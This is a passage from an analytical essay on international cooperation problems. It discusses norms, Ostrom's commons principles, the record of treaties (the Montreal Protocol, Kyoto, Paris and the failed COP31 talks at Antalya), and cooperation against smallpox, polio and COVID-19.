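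Accurate information about others' plans can even reduce participation. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, the economist Davide Cantoni and three colleagues asked university students whether they planned to go and how many other students they expected to go. They then told some of the students how many planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march. They apparently treated the march as a public good that others would supply.

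### When misperception is the real obstacle

False beliefs about others hold a norm in place only if people would act differently once they knew the truth. In a stag hunt, that depends on the tipping point. Raising people's estimate of how many others contribute from 43 to 69 percent, the gap in the global survey, would persuade someone who contributes only when they expect half of the population to do so. It would not change the behavior of someone who needs only a quarter, because they were already contributing, or of someone who needs three quarters, because 69 percent is still too low.

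In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the earlier example with ten countries, better information does not remove the temptation to free-ride. Learning that others will contribute can still persuade conditional cooperators to contribute too, but it can also reassure people who would rather leave the work to others, as it seems to have done in Hong Kong.

Misperception is therefore most likely to be the main obstacle when most people already want the change but hold back for fear of disapproval, as in the Saudi experiment. If the obstacle is a real penalty for moving first, information about preferences may still help by giving people a signal to move together, but lowering the penalty or raising the benefit is more reliable. These two measures succeeded in 11 of 12 societies in the California experiment. Where a norm has become a sign of loyalty, as in the experiment with partisan images, people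 who care mainly about what their own side thinks may give little weight to a national majority.

For global problems, the beliefs of officials may matter more than those of the public. If 89 percent of people want their government to do more, a government that underestimates this support may be too cautious. But officials' beliefs are hard to correct. In two field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11 percent looked at the data, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

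## The record of commons, the ozone treaty and the climate treaties

Laboratory games last an hour or two, but some communities have shared a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal for centuries without ruining it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared these communities with others that had failed and looked for what the successful ones had in common.

### A Swiss pasture and its rules

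In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers owned their fields and hay meadows but grazed their cows together on the mountain in summer. Hardin would have expected this arrangement to end in ruin. In 1483 the villagers set up an association to run the shared land, and denied grazing rights to outsiders who bought property in the village. A rule of 1517 barred farmers from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. Winter feed came mostly from a farmer's own meadows, so farmers could not easily raise their limits.

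The rule was also easy to check. The villagers counted the cows as soon as the herd reached the mountain, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many cows it had sent. A local official could fine anyone who went over the limit, and kept half the fine.

Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases like this one. Several have no good equivalent in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty.

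| Ostrom's principle | Closest equivalent for the climate |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | None, since no state can keep another from using the atmosphere |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Each country sets its own target |
| Users can help change the rules | Every state takes part, and almost any of them can block a decision |
| Monitors who answer to the users | States report their own emissions, and international experts review the reports |
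| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences | None |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Negotiations that can take years |
| Outside authorities let the users make their own rules | States need nobody's permission, but no authority backs up their agreements |
| Layers of organisation, for larger resources | Cities, regions and companies have their own policies, with loose links to national ones |

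Ostrom argued that most users of a commons are conditional cooperators, who will keep a rule if they can see that others keep it. Monitoring that takes little effort therefore reassures them as well as catching cheats. The economist Devesh Rustagi and two colleagues found support for this among 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because these members spent more time on patrol.

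Researchers have since tested the principles on many more cases. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found the evidence supported the principles well, though they thought some needed more precise wording. But a community that already gets along will find it easier to appoint monitors, so the monitors in these studies may be a result of cooperation as well as a cause. Randomised trials in six countries, published in 2021, addressed this problem by introducing monitoring in 400 communities and comparing them with 347 others. Monitoring modestly reduced the use of forests and water.

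Ostrom's original cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, all within one country. *Revisiting the Commons*, which she published with four colleagues in 1999, listed reasons why their success might not carry over to the whole planet. States must usually agree unanimously, they have less in common than neighbours do, and they have only one planet, so they can't learn from failures elsewhere. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* identifies a more basic obstacle. In models of how groups develop sustainable rules, a group must control its own resource so that it gains by looking after it, but no country controls the atmosphere in this way.

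Penalties have a similar problem of scale. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2012) models a commons in which free riders cause damage beyond the reach of the institutions that punish them. Whether the commons survived depended strongly on how far the punishment reached. National governments can punish polluters at home but have to rely on treaties to punish those abroad.

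### What treaties have achieved

States have signed more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties with more than two members. They combined the results of the 82 stronger studies.

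The review found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security, and some may even have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman reported that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to more child labour. They suggested that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

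The review also compared four features of treaty design. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, made a detectable difference, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. This agrees with the theory of self-enforcing treaties, although the evidence is limited. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports enforcement mechanisms in 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties, 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the 28 others. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore rests on two treaties. States may also accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply.

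Treaties negotiated in smaller forums seemed to do better, as smaller groups did in laboratory experiments. But the successful forums included the World Trade Organization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which deal mainly with economic matters, so the subject of the treaties may explain their success better than the size of the forum.

The timing of the effects is also hard to interpret. Studies found the largest effects when a country signed a treaty, smaller ones when it ratified and none when the treaty came into force. Hoffman and colleagues took this to mean that negotiating and signing change behaviour through social pressure. It may also be that governments sign when they are about to change anyway.

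To compare outcomes as different as torture and tariffs, the researchers converted each estimate into a Z-statistic, which divides an effect by its standard error. This measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was, so a treaty with a big effect on a few countries can score lower than one with a small effect on many.

Later research has found at least one kind of environmental treaty to be more effective than earlier studies did. Isaksen (2018) studied three European protocols on air pollution, which covered sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, and found that all three had led to sizeable cuts in emissions. Earlier studies had found little or no effect from the first two, but Isaksen argued that those studies relied on weak data and doubtful assumptions. Isaksen used a new set of emissions data and estimated what each country would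 have emitted without the protocols. The members were mostly neighbours whose pollution fell on one another, which gave each a stronger reason to act than a country has to protect the global climate.

Countries can punish a trade offender by raising tariffs on it alone, but most environmental problems allow no such targeted penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) pointed out in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that cooperation on trade is therefore less vulnerable to free riding than cooperation on a global public good. The ozone treaty, the most successful environmental treaty, used trade restrictions to gain the same advantage.

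### Why ozone was easier than climate

Refrigerators, spray cans and foams once contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to limit these gases. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, all UN members later ratified the treaty, and rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

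Ozone depletion came from fewer sources than climate change does. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore regulate the gases at the factory. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, boilers, farms and forests in every country, and controlling them affects how billions of people live.

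CFCs were also easier to replace than fossil fuels. Manufacturers could switch to other gases or methods and still make refrigerators, and most consumers hardly noticed. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy when climate talks began, and the alternatives then cost far more.

The United States had unusually strong reasons to act on ozone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official American estimates for the Montreal Protocol with economists' estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

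| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone: the US acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone: all members act | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Climate: members carry out Kyoto | $12 billion | $325 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about $65 for each dollar it spent on protecting the ozone layer, even if no other country had acted, so it faced no prisoner's dilemma. Under Kyoto, it would have gained less than 4 cents per dollar, even with the other members taking part.

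The contrast between the ozone treaty and Kyoto is probably too sharp. The ozone figures include lives saved from skin cancer well into the 22nd century, while Kyoto set limits for only five years and left out the fastest-growing emitters. Some recent estimates of climate damage are also much higher. The economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, for example, calculated that the United States would gain by cutting its emissions even if no other country did. Their damage estimate is several times larger than most others, and economists still disagree about it.

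Poorer countries had less to gain from saving the ozone layer and less money to spend on it. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to pay the additional cost of giving up CFCs. The fund has since spent billions of dollars. China and India had both held out for this help, and joined in 1991 and 1992. The fund could cover much of the cost because the cost was small. Climate finance has to pay for new energy systems as well as protection against floods and heat, and donors and recipients still disagree about who owes how much.

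*Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability. The treaty's voting rules are part of that flexibility. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of both the rich and the poor countries voting can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. The climate talks have never adopted a voting rule for such decisions, so they depend on consensus.

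### Trade restrictions or cheap substitutes

The Montreal Protocol banned members from importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later from exporting CFCs to them. *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) distinguishes treaties that ask states to act in the common interest, treaties that punish free riders and treaties that coordinate behaviour. Barrett argues that Montreal's trade restrictions turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, as the penalties on outsiders did in the earlier ten-country example.

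For the threat of trade restrictions to work, enough countries had to join at the start. The treaty came into force only after 11 countries that together consumed at least two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so the first restrictions closed most of the world market to outsiders. The threat was also believable because members gained by carrying it out. Without the restrictions, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to its members.

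South Korea, a large exporter of goods that used these chemicals, joined in 1992. Taiwan, which could not join because it is not a UN member, followed the rules anyway. Fear of losing export markets seems to have influenced both. Since every country eventually joined, members rarely had to use the restrictions, as the theory predicts for a threat that works.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* gives a different explanation. The danger of skin cancer was easy to communicate, scientists agreed on the cause and the remedy, reasonable substitutes were available, and most countries expected to gain more than they spent. On this view, the trade restrictions helped with a problem that was already fairly easy. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found evidence for this view in the emissions cuts of the late 1980s, when many countries reduced their CFC emissions further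 and earlier than the treaty required.

But the substitutes were partly a product of the treaty. DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. It needed some assurance that customers would pay more for the new chemicals, which a treaty limiting the old ones provided. The two explanations also fit different countries. The United States would have gained by acting alone, so it did not need to be threatened. Trade restrictions and money mattered more for countries that had little interest in the ozone layer and could have become a refuge for CFC production.

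The ozone treaty survived at least one serious case of cheating. A 2018 study reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists later used measurements from Japan and South Korea to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. The violation went unnoticed for years, even though the gas leaves a trace in the atmosphere that producers cannot hide.

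Barrett concluded that climate negotiators should make more use of coordination. In slides for a talk called *The Paris Agreement*, he described the international system as "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". He pointed out that the Montreal Protocol had reduced greenhouse gases by four to five times as much as Kyoto tried to, because CFCs also warm the planet. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Barrett suggested similar agreements on shipping, aluminium, electric cars and power lines.

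Oil tankers show how a technical standard can make a treaty easier to enforce. For decades, treaties limited how much oily water tankers could discharge at sea, and crews broke the limits because nobody was watching. From the 1970s, states required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water to keep it free of oil. Inspectors can see in port whether a ship has them. Once enough ports required the tanks, a ship without them was of little use to its owner. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that nearly all tankers complied with the equipment rules, while violations of the discharge limits remained common.

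The whole climate problem would be harder to turn into a coordination problem. The trade restrictions on CFCs covered a narrow set of products, whereas almost everything countries trade takes energy to make. Even with a link to trade, as Barrett and Dannenberg stressed, countries would still face a coordination problem, and too few might join.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol had no trade restrictions. It required industrialised countries to bring their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012, and set no limits for developing countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 percent of the shortfall, but it could avoid the penalty by refusing a new target or by leaving.

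All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol for its whole first period complied with it, though nine had to buy emission credits to do so. Yet studies have found that the treaty had little effect on emissions. Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso estimated that countries with targets emitted about 7 percent less carbon dioxide than similar countries without them. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler compared individual members with combinations of countries whose emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty, and found very little evidence of any reduction.

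Even when countries cut their own emissions, global emissions may not have fallen. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with targets cut their domestic emissions by about 7 percent, but that the carbon emitted to make everything they consumed did not fall, because they imported more goods from countries without targets.

States complied fully with Kyoto but it had little effect, which fits the earlier point that states readily keep treaties that require little of them. Emissions in Russia and Ukraine had collapsed with the Soviet economy, so their targets required no effort, and they had surplus permits to sell. In 2008, Barrett called Kyoto's limits too generous but warned that stricter ones would not help unless a new treaty could also keep countries in and make them comply. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes Røgeberg and colleagues, who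 called Kyoto "a largely ineffective treaty".

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement replaced negotiated national targets with pledges that each country sets for itself. Its members aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, each country submits a new pledge, which should go further than its last one. Each country must report on its progress, and the members review their collective progress. The committee that oversees compliance cannot punish any of them.

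This design made it easy to join, and nearly every country did. Repeated reviews were meant to lead countries to promise more and then do more. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea in a laboratory game in which some groups reviewed one another's pledges. They predicted that reviews would raise the group's target and the individual pledges, but not the amounts that players actually contributed, and the results matched. Players contributed more than purely self-interested players would have, but less than they had pledged, and their pledges fell short of the target.

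In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett called enforcement the biggest challenge for such agreements, because countries are tempted to free ride and some will not cut emissions unless they are assured that others will too.

President Donald Trump began withdrawing the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. It was the country's second exit, after one in 2020 that President Joe Biden reversed. The agreement has no penalty for leaving. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that the second withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming.

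### Emissions and the failure at Antalya

In its next annual assessment, published in October 2026, UNEP estimated global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other gases by their warming effect. That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion tonnes, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). Emissions from fossil fuels rose, but the total fell because land use released less carbon, partly due to fewer wildfires. Over the past decade, 63 countries have reduced their emissions and 124 have increased them.

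| What countries do | Projected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out their pledges and keep up similar efforts | 2.6°C |
| Also meet all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

Weak pledges are a bigger part of the problem than countries' failure to keep them. If countries met their current pledges in full, warming would be only 0.2°C lower than under existing policies. The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), while the path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C requires a cut of 45 percent. Even on that path, warming reaches 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has only about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

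The gap between pledges and policies also looks smaller than it did, mainly because UNEP no longer counts the American pledge. The projection for pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 report to 2.6°C, partly for the same reason. A revision of past emissions also contributed, as the report's co-author Anne Olhoff explained in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

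The next annual climate summit, COP31, took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Turkey and Australia, which led the talks, proposed an overarching decision called the Antalya Pact. Its final draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C, called for deep cuts in emissions and set a goal for electricity to supply 35 percent of the energy people use by 2035. It did not mention fossil fuels, although countries had agreed at a summit in Dubai three years earlier to move away from them.

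COP31 ended on 22 November, after almost two extra days of talks, with no overarching decision, the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Vasilopoulos in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept the proposed text. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of any explicit wording about a fossil fuel phase-out. The United States did not attend.

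Countries did adopt several narrower decisions. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) lists a work programme on climate finance and a three-year extension of the work programme on a "just transition" for workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels. Talks on cutting emissions ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected. Rich countries had promised in 2025 to help triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035, but at Antalya the parties could not agree on the starting amount to triple, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reported.

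Free riding only partly explains this failure. An oil exporter may lose from a rapid move away from fossil fuels even if every other country takes part, and a consensus rule allows it to block a text. The EU argued that a weak text would be worse than none because it would retreat from earlier commitments. The practical loss is hard to judge. The pact would have carried no penalties, and the Paris Agreement and national pledges remain in force. More than 90 countries backed a separate initiative on electrification, which did not need everyone's consent.

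### Cheaper energy and Europe's border charge

Projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, according to a UNEP statement repeated in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, although part of that drop came from changes in method. The agreement may have contributed to the longer decline since its adoption by giving governments and investors a common expectation about the future, but nobody can observe the same decade without it.

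Cheaper technology is a more visible cause. Since 2015 clean power capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast, according to Geekweek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026). Coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than forecasters projected.

A few countries paid much of the early cost of solar power. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for it, which created a market when panels were still expensive. Chinese manufacturers then expanded production, and the price of panels fell by around 90 percent in the 2010s. Countries that had contributed nothing could now afford solar power. This resembles the earlier example in which a subsidy carries a technology past its tipping point, although it happened without a treaty. Cheap solar power has not stopped fossil fuel emissions from rising, and many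 uses of fossil fuels, such as long-distance flights and cement making, still have no comparably cheap substitute.

The European Union has also begun to use trade measures. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is a carbon charge on imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. After a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions, the charge took legal effect on 1 January 2026. Under rules that the EU amended in 2025, importers start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027, at a price linked to what European factories pay for their emissions. The charge begins at a small fraction of the full rate and rises until 2034, as European factories lose their free permits.

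The EU's carbon border charge is a partial version of a climate club. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid at home, so a foreign government can adopt its own price and collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. In 2025, Turkey passed a law to create a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. The European charge was probably one of several reasons for these changes, and the price in a carbon market can be very low.

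Unlike Nordhaus's proposed tariff, the charge falls only on the emissions from a few goods, so a country that sells little steel or cement to Europe has almost no reason to respond. The charge has still provoked opposition. India calls it a non-tariff barrier, and countries could not settle the dispute over such measures at the 2025 summit (Dinakar, 2025, *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit*). In a trade deal with the United States that year, the EU also promised to work on more flexibility for American exporters.

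## The record of cooperation against infectious disease

Smallpox eradication was easier for countries to agree to than climate treaties are. A country that got rid of the disease protected its own people first, whereas the benefits a country pays for under a climate treaty mostly go to others. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, and in 1967 it still infected more than 10 million people a year.

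### Smallpox

Eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that it requires every country to eliminate the disease, so even countries free of smallpox for decades kept vaccinating until the last country had eliminated it. A country also gained more from eliminating smallpox once its neighbours had, because the virus was then less likely to return.

Some countries could not afford to eliminate smallpox on their own. Suppose that ten countries will each gain 4 once the disease is gone, but the last country that has it would have to spend 5 to eliminate it, for a net loss of 1. If any one of the other nine pays 2 of that 5, the last country nets 1 and the donor nets 2. On these numbers, a lack of money should never stop the campaign, although each of the nine would prefer another to pay.

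Money was a constant problem for the campaign to eradicate smallpox. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a ten-year campaign to the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO). He promised 25 million doses of vaccine to start it, according to a case study by the Center for Global Development. The assembly, which had turned down the idea in 1953, approved it unanimously in 1959, but governments then gave little money. In 1966 a plan for a stronger campaign, with a WHO budget of $2.4 million a year, passed by only two votes.

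From 1967 to 1979 the smallpox campaign cost about $23 million a year. International donors paid $98 million of the total, and the countries where smallpox was endemic paid $200 million. The Center for Global Development calculated that the United States, the largest donor, saves the sum of all its contributions every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it. For the world as a whole, the benefits were more than 400 times the cost.

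At the height of the Cold War, the Soviet Union gave most of the vaccine for smallpox eradication and the United States gave much of the money. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* gives three reasons the two cooperated: the WHO acted as a go-between, eradication served each superpower's own interests, and health experts could work fairly independently of politics. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back from Asia, and one of them started an outbreak in Moscow in the winter of 1959–60. Neither side had to reveal military secrets or give up an advantage over the other.

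Smallpox was also easier to eradicate because it had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years. Health workers could therefore look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each case, which worked better than trying to vaccinate 80 percent of every population. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. CSIS counts this as the only success among seven attempts to eradicate a human disease.

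### Polio

The campaign against polio began in 1988, when the disease paralysed about 350,000 children a year in 125 countries. It has cost more than $20 billion and cut cases of wild polio by over 99 percent. Two of the three types of wild virus are gone. The third survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which reported 12 cases in 2023 and 99 in 2024.

Polio is harder to detect than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread through a city before anyone notices. Children also need several doses of the oral vaccine. When one area refuses vaccination, it can undo progress in other countries. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. The virus then spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it.

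The last countries also have less reason to finish eradicating polio than the weakest-link model assumes. In a poor district with hardly any polio, parents may care more about clean water or measles, and wonder why foreigners keep sending them polio vaccine. In Pakistan, militants have killed many vaccinators, and suspicion of vaccinators grew after the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. Taliban authorities in Afghanistan have restricted house-to-house vaccination. More money will not necessarily solve such problems, and in 2025 the campaign announced that it expected a 40 percent budget cut for 2026.

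Eradicating wild poliovirus will leave one more coordination problem. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which can regain its strength if it circulates for long among unvaccinated people. A country that stops vaccinating is therefore at risk as long as another still uses the live vaccine. To prevent this for one type of the virus, 155 countries and territories dropped that type from their oral vaccine within the same two weeks in the spring of 2016. They coordinated almost perfectly, but virus from earlier vaccination was still circulating in some places, and outbreaks have since paralysed more than 3,000 children.

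### Leaving vaccination to others

Individuals have a different problem from states. Suppose each person with a disease would infect five others if nobody were immune. If 80 percent of people are immune, four of those five infections don't happen, so each case leads to only one more and the number of cases doesn't grow. Above 80 percent, the disease dies out. The threshold is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of people each case would infect in a population without immunity.

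In 2004 the mathematical biologists Chris Bauch and David Earn worked out what self-interested parents would do about a childhood disease of this kind. An unvaccinated child's risk of ever catching the disease depends on *p*, the share of children who get the vaccine. In the long run, this risk is

1 − 1/(*R*(1 − *p*)).

With *R* = 5, the risk falls as follows:

| Share of children vaccinated | Risk that an unvaccinated child ever catches the disease |
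|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% |

If parents believe the vaccine is half as dangerous as the disease, they will vaccinate only while the risk of catching the disease is above 50 percent, so coverage settles at 60 percent. If they think it is a tenth as dangerous, coverage reaches about 78 percent. As long as they see any risk in the vaccine, coverage stays below 80 percent, because near that level an unvaccinated child is almost safe. Voluntary vaccination by purely selfish people therefore can't eliminate the disease.

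Bauch and Earn also predicted that coverage would be slow to recover after a vaccine scare. This fits what happened in Britain in the 1970s, when reports linking the whooping cough vaccine to brain damage cut the share of children vaccinated from about 80 percent to about 30 percent. Large epidemics followed, and coverage took more than a decade to recover.

But many countries vaccinate over 90 percent of their children against measles, so most parents don't behave like those in the model. Some countries require vaccination before a child can start school, which gives parents a direct incentive to vaccinate. Many people also seem to see vaccination as a duty. In experiments by the psychologists Lars Korn and Robert Böhm and two colleagues, participants who favoured vaccination were less generous to people who had refused it.

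The model fits COVID-19 less well. The vaccines prevented severe illness much better than they prevented infection, and the virus kept circulating in highly vaccinated countries. Nobody could safely rely on other people's immunity, so there was less to gain from free riding.

### COVID-19 between states

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and several companies had working vaccines before the end of the year. This work was the best-effort part of the problem, in which a few successes were enough for everyone. But only one person can use a dose of vaccine, so doses are not a public good. While doses and masks were scarce, any that one country kept were unavailable to others.

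By late April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or restricted exports of masks, medicines and other supplies, according to the World Trade Organization. Each ban reduced the supply available to everyone else and gave other governments a reason to impose their own. Germany stopped exports of protective equipment in early March, even to other members of the European Union. The EU soon persuaded its members to lift their bans on exports to one another by restricting exports from the bloc as a whole.

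Rich countries bought Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The public health researchers Anthony So and Joshua Woo counted orders for 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020. Rich countries, with 14 percent of the world's people, had reserved 51 percent of those doses. Each government had good reason to order from several companies, since most of the vaccines might have failed. When most of them succeeded, these governments held far more doses than they needed while poorer countries were still waiting for theirs.

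The WHO and two other international health organisations set up COVAX in 2020 as a common pool through which rich and poor countries would buy vaccines together and receive them in proportion to population. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the most vulnerable 20 percent of people in each country. By then it had delivered fewer than 1 billion, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

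COVAX, the pooled buying program for COVID-19 vaccines, could not punish members who bought elsewhere. Rich countries could join it as insurance and still make their own deals, and they bought much of the early supply before COVAX had the money to compete. COVAX also depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports until late in the year.

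The mathematician Sam Moore and colleagues estimated that sharing vaccines according to need would have prevented more than a million deaths by the end of 2021. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model that assumes poorer countries could have administered every dose they received, but the hoarding would still be harmful under any plausible correction. Governments answer to their own voters, and few politicians could have sent doses abroad while people at home were dying for lack of them. A binding promise made before the emergency might have been easier to keep, although India's export ban broke such commitments.

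Countries also learned that reporting an outbreak honestly could hurt them. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa within days, although the variant had already spread elsewhere.

### Masks and distancing

Within countries, people had to decide whether to wear masks and keep their distance, and enforcement was often impossible. A mask protects its wearer as well as other people, so the incentive to free ride was weaker than it is for greenhouse gas emissions. The burden of these measures was also temporary.

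People's expectations of others mattered, as Bicchieri's account of norms would predict. In a survey experiment in nine countries, she and her colleagues asked respondents how likely an imaginary person was to stay at home and keep a distance from others. Respondents rated this 55 percent more likely when told that most people around the person did so and approved of it than when told that few did. The effect was stronger among respondents who trusted science. However, these guesses about an imaginary person are weak evidence of what people actually do.

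In a trial in Bangladesh, the economist Jason Abaluck and colleagues observed mask-wearing directly. The trial covered more than 340,000 adults and compared about 300 villages where the team promoted masks with about 300 where it did not. The team gave out free masks, enlisted local leaders and sent people to remind those without a mask to put one on. The share of people wearing a mask properly rose from 13 to 42 percent. Adding text messages, public pledges or payments to the village made no further difference.

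Infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent in the Bangladeshi villages that received masks. Other researchers have questioned this figure, because the staff knew which villages these were and enrolled more people there. The objection does not apply to the large rise in mask wearing, though much of that rise disappeared within a few months.

Mask mandates also helped. The psychologist Cornelia Betsch and colleagues surveyed about 7,000 people in Germany in the spring of 2020, when German states were making masks compulsory. More people wore masks once the mandates took effect, and respondents tended to see a voluntary policy as less fair. This fits the behaviour of conditional cooperators, who dislike making an effort that others skip.

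In the United States, mask wearing and distancing became signs of political loyalty. The psychologist Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues used phone location data to estimate that people in counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 distanced 14 percent less between March and May 2020 than people in counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. The researchers adjusted for income, population density and infection rates, but rural life and different jobs may still explain some of the gap. The pattern resembles the experiment with partisan images, in which groups split even though everyone would have gained from switching together.

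Norms also lasted longer when they were easy to follow. The political scientist Anna Petherick and colleagues found that distancing declined during 2020 in the 14 countries they studied, while mask wearing became more common.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments tried to agree on how to share pathogen samples and medical products before the next emergency. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. But states cannot sign or ratify it until they agree on an annex about pathogen access and benefit sharing. The annex is meant to get samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens to researchers quickly, and the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments to everyone who needs them.

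Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would donate at least 10 percent of these products during a pandemic and reserve another 10 percent for the WHO at cost (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). None of this can take effect without the annex.

The main dispute is between the EU and a large group of developing countries led by the African states. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) compares the two models that negotiators received in July 2026.

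| | African states' "federated" model | EU's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Control of samples and raw data | Stays with the country or region that provides them | Existing laboratories and databases share them under common rules |
| Access | Users first sign binding terms | Several routes, with different conditions |
| Priority | Guaranteed benefits for providers | Speed and broad participation |

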